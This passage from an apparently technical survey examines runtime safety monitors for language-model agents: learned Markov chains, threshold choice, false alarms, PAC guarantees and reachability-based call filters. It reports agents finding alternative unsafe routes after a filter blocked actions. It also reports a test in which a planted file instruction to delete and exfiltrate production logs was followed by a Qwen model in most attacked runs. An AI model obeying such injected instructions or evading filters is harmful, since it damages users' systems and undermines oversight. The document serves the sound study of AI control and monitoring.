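The most direct remedy is to compare the model's predictions with what happens in use. The engineers could randomly pick 500 finished runs on ambiguous tickets and have reviewers judge each refund. If the chain is right, about 21 of the refunds will be wrong, give or take nine. If the reviewers find 40, some assumption has failed, and the runs they have just read are the best place to find out which one.

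## Checking a learned model while the agent runs

Engineers can also use a chain fitted to past runs to check a new run as it happens. For each state, they compute the probability that a run will stay safe from there on. The scaffold then looks up the current state's probability at every step and intervenes if it is below a threshold. Most published experiments with Markov models of agents concern this use.

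The most developed system is PROBGUARD, whose predicates and smoothing rule came up earlier. Wang and colleagues (2025) described a first version in *Pro2Guard*, and a revised paper for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference, uses the new name.

### How PROBGUARD works

One rule for a household agent is that it must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a time limit while the stove is on. Each state for this rule combines three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the limit has passed.

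The software learns the chain from smoothed counts of the transitions in recorded runs. The published algorithm keeps collecting runs until every state has enough observations for a PAC guarantee.

PRISM then computes `P=? [ G !"hazard" ]`, the probability of never reaching the hazard, from each state. In one example, the hazard is a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. The probability of staying safe is 0.96 at the start of a run and 0.66 once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would intervene at that point, two steps before the hazard.

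A chain doesn't record how long it has been in a state, so Wang and colleagues track deadlines by pairing each state with a small automaton, as Agentproof does for rules about the past. Suppose an agent walks away from a lit stove, the limit is ten minutes, and the agent has a 0.2 probability of returning each minute. At first, the chance that it stays away too long is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. After eight minutes away, it is 0.8², or 64%. Without the automaton, the chain's estimate would be the same at both times.

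When the probability is too low, the monitor can stop the run or re-prompt the language model with the current state, the reason the risk is high and a request to reconsider. The first version could also request the user's approval or carry out a fixed action, such as slowing a car.

Solving the chain takes about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, the software can solve it once for every state and store the answers. Each decision then takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for a 16-state chain, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

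### Safety and completion in the household tests

The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini at temperature zero and did tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of hazardous household tasks. Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs. In the 2025 version, they also tested AgentSpec, a tool that enforces hand-written rules. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the lowest and highest share of runs that could have been both complete and safe. It is a range because a run can reach its goal and still pass through an unsafe state.

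| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 19% to 59% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 8% to 10% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 15% to 20% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 20% to 41% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 20% to 49% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 34% to 48% |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% | 40% to 59% |

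Stopping runs at the strictest threshold removed nearly all the unsafe ones and most of the useful ones. It also lowered the share of runs completed safely, from at least 19% to at most 10%. Re-prompting kept far more completions, but the paper doesn't report how many of the unmonitored completions were unsafe, so it's unclear whether re-prompting raised the share completed safely.

Losing some of these completions may not be a drawback, because one of the tasks is to heat a fork in the microwave, and completing it creates a hazard.

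AgentSpec's hand-written rules led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than PROBGUARD with a stopping threshold of 0.5 or 0.3. PROBGUARD had fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec only at settings where it also completed fewer tasks. PROBGUARD's advantage is that engineers define an unsafe state instead of writing a rule for each dangerous action.

The stop rule explains why completion falls so steeply. If the chain were exact, the monitor would let a run begin only when its chance of staying safe was at least the threshold. If stopping is harmless, it can't make a run unsafe, so at a threshold of 0.9 at most 10% of runs could become unsafe. But the rule also stops every run before its first action if the task's risk is above 10%. Many tasks probably exceeded that limit, since 40.63% of unmonitored runs were unsafe.

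GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. No one appears to have tested PROBGUARD, or any similar intervention, on a language model known to date from 2026. A newer model might run into fewer hazards, which would make a larger share of the monitor's alarms false.

### Warnings and false alarms in driving

The other tests used Apollo 9.0, a self-driving system, in simulated traffic. Apollo uses no language model, so these results are evidence about the method but not about language-model agents. The 2026 paper reports the share of safe runs that set off an alarm in six scenarios. The 2025 paper reports warning times before a collision or traffic violation in seven scenarios.

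The two versions define the threshold in opposite ways. The first version intervened when the probability of a violation rose above the threshold, so its 0.7 corresponds to 0.3 in the current version. The table converts the older results to the current definition and assumes that the revision did not change the results themselves, which was true for the household agent.

| Threshold for staying safe | Scenarios with a warning | Warning time | False alarms |
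|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

Wang and colleagues recommend 0.3 as a practical threshold because it raised no false alarms, but if the conversion is right, it also gave almost no warnings. At 0.7, the monitor warned of every violation but also raised a false alarm in every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

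In one learned chain for a left-turn scenario, the car's chance of avoiding a collision is 58% when it is moving with no vehicle ahead, 53% when it is almost stationary, and 43% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. An alarm that sounds when this chance falls below 70% would sound in all three cases, whereas a 50% threshold would flag only the third. The probabilities are this low because the scenario is a stress test, and they would not apply to an ordinary left turn.

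Computing a prediction took about 101 milliseconds on average. The paper suggests checking only every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, which would be often enough when warnings come several seconds ahead, but not when they come with the shortest notice.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold is useful only if the risk changes noticeably before harm occurs. In the data-handling tasks that Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded, the chance of a violation within five steps was between 56% and 67% from every state. A threshold outside that range flags either every run at its first step or none of them. In their communication tasks, the chance rose from 85% at "mild" risk to 97% at "elevated" risk, so a violation was already likely at the lower level.

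The scaffold must also be able to observe the state. In the refund agent's chain, *check* means that a wrong proposal is waiting to be checked, but the scaffold can observe only that a proposal is waiting, not whether it is wrong. On ambiguous tickets, 40 of 130 proposals were wrong, so the risk at that point is (40/130) × 0.138, or 4.3%. This is the same as the risk before the proposal, so no threshold could distinguish the two moments.

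A monitor can detect a rejection, however. In the version of the agent that repeats its mistakes, the risk on ambiguous tickets is 7.4% at the start and 15.4% after a rejection, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would act after the first rejection. If it then hands the ticket to a person, 3.1% of runs end in a wrong refund and 28% are handed over.

One way to set the threshold is to compare costs. If a wrong refund costs the shop $100 and a person's time costs $10 per ticket, handing the ticket to a person looks worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the person's time costs only $5, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the monitor immediately hands over every ambiguous ticket.

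But this rule hands the ticket over too early. Letting the agent try once and handing over after a rejection costs 0.031 × $100 + 0.28 × $5, or about $4.50 per ticket. The rule overstates the danger of continuing because the 7.4% is calculated as if nobody will step in later. Instead of comparing a fixed probability with a threshold, engineers can add the handover to the model as an action and use Storm or PRISM to find the policy with the lowest expected cost.

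False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor warned of violations 3.7 steps ahead on average, but more than half of the test runs contained a violation. If only 3% of runs contained one, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed at 94.7% and 11.8%, 1,000 runs would produce about 28 correct alarms and 114 false ones. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 5% to 27%.

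They also compared the monitor with a language model that judged each action. The judge caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms on 38% of safe runs. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it caught 58% of violations but raised false alarms on 47% of safe runs. The chain has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a separate set of probabilities for each type of task.

None of these comparisons measures whether an alarm came at a good time. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 simulated multi-step runs, defines an optimal window for intervening that is late enough to leave normal work undisturbed and early enough to prevent irreversible harm.

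### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a probability computed from the learned chain is, with high confidence, close to the true one. The proof assumes that the algorithm collects runs until it meets its stopping rule, but the experiments used a fixed 30 runs per task or scenario.

Their own analysis, which follows Bazille and colleagues, requires many more runs. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, guaranteeing a single property takes 185 to 1,016 runs. The stronger guarantee, which covers every CTL property at once, takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models.

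With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.25 for the probability that a run stays safe from the start. If the estimate is 0.7, the true value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, a range that includes three of the four household thresholds. The margin is even wider for states that few runs visit.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are fewer than the bounds require, but argue that the monitor works well in practice. The household results partly support this, since the drop in unsafe runs was measured directly and doesn't depend on the proof, but they don't justify calling the monitor's individual probabilities guaranteed.

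More runs would not close the whole gap, because the paper states that the guarantee covers estimation error and not a poor abstraction.

### Interventions change what the model learns

A chain learned from unmonitored runs describes the agent without the monitor. This is harmless if the monitor only stops runs, because a stopped run takes no further steps. If the monitor re-prompts the agent, the agent continues with a new message in its prompt, and the runs used to learn the chain don't show what the agent does after such a message.

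Suppose a warning after each rejection lowers the refund agent's chance of proposing a wrong refund from 60% to 30% and raises its chance of proposing the right one from 25% to 50%. The risk after a rejection then falls from 15.4% to 5.4%. The old chain still gives 15.4%, so the monitor continues to issue warnings, which is fine as long as they work.

If engineers refit the chain to the monitored runs and the logs don't record the warnings, the new chain gives a 94.6% chance of staying safe after a rejection. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor stops issuing warnings and the risk returns to 15.4%. The engineers should therefore record each intervention as an action in the model, with its own transition probabilities.

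Stopping a run also removes the evidence of whether stopping was necessary. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) fits a transition matrix to the runs of a deployed agent and adds warnings to the agent's prompt, for example after 14 exploratory steps without progress. The system also had a rule that ended long runs, but the developers switched it off after finding in usage data that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded. They could not have learned this if the rule had ended every such run. One way to collect this evidence safely is to let a random share of flagged runs continue in a test environment.

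When a filter blocks an action, the agent may also find another way to do the same harm. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one study. A chain learned before the filter was added would contain few of those routes.

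### Learning during use

PROBGUARD's chain stays fixed once learned, and its developers list online updates as future work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead learns the model while the agent works. A developer using AgentGuard lists the states, actions and requirements in a configuration file and adds one function call that reports each step the agent takes. A background process counts the reported transitions and updates an MDP whose actions are the agent's tools. At intervals, it writes the MDP in the PRISM language and runs Storm to check the requirements. If a result crosses a limit, the software alerts a person or runs a response the developer has chosen.

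Koohestani applied this kind of runtime checking to RepairAgent, which uses 14 tools to fix bugs and moves through stages such as understanding the bug and trying a fix. The queries are for the maximum probability of a successful fix, the minimum expected number of cycles, and the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix.

The last query is nearly useless when tools are free choices. A scheduler can avoid writing a fix by never calling the tool that writes one, so the answer is 1 as soon as the logs contain some way to continue or finish without it. The other two queries assume the best possible choice of tool at each step, as in TriCEGAR, which Koohestani co-wrote later. In the paper's example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A Markov chain would use these frequencies, which describe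 the agent's habits, but the MDP's queries ignore them.

Continuous learning also responds slowly to change if it weights all observations equally. Suppose the refund agent's check passed 10% of wrong proposals over 1,000 cases, and an update to the language model raises this to 30%. After 100 more cases, the estimate is only 11.8%. An estimate from only the latest 200 cases is 20%, but has more sampling noise.

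The paper is a proof of concept and reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or running times. Koohestani notes that repeatedly rechecking the whole model could take a lot of computation for complex agents and that developers still have to define the states by hand.

### Modeling only the environment

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids the feedback problem by leaving the language model out of the learned model, which estimates only how the environment responds to each type of tool call in each state. An intervention may change which calls the language model makes, but a file system still responds to "delete" in the same way. The analysis takes the worst case over all choices of call, so its result covers any language model.

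The method produces a filter, a list of the calls allowed in each state. The agent can always hand control to a person, which ends the run safely. If a row of the model has $k$ possible next states and $n$ observations, the true probabilities differ from the estimates by at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

in total, for all $R$ rows at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 rows, two next states, 4,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.064, which lets about 3 percentage points of probability move to the worse outcome. If a row has too few observations, the method allows any probabilities at all. It then forbids calls, one at a time, until the worst-case risk within a fixed number of steps is below the limit.

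The number of observations $n$ in an agent's logs is not fixed in advance, because how often the agent reaches a state depends on what happened earlier. Baheri and Wei therefore choose $n$ for each row before looking at the data and use exactly the first $n$ observations.

The test of the filter used a simulated file system and 4,000 recorded runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A model built directly from the counts gave the dangerous moves probability zero and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm in every trial. The new method treated the unseen moves as possible and forbade 4.2% of the state and action pairs, after which no adversary could cause harm and the scripted agent still succeeded 99% of the time. Forbidding every call seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of the pairs.

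The same filter, without refitting, controlled three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the largest model at temperature zero followed the instruction in 31 of 39 attacked runs. With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs across all the agents was unsafe. The largest model's success rate stayed at 55.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because blocking a call led it to request the confirmation it had skipped.

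The method requires someone to list every possible result of each call, and leaving one out invalidates the guarantee. It also requires the environment to satisfy the Markov assumption. The file-system result depends little on probabilities, since the filter blocks a handful of clearly dangerous calls that an engineer could have forbidden by hand.

It fits the refund agent poorly. The probability that paying a refund causes harm changes with the language model, because whether a payment is wrong depends on what the model proposed. A customer's reply also depends on how the agent words its message. The filter could prevent the agent from paying without a check, but it could not certify how often the check lets a wrong refund through.
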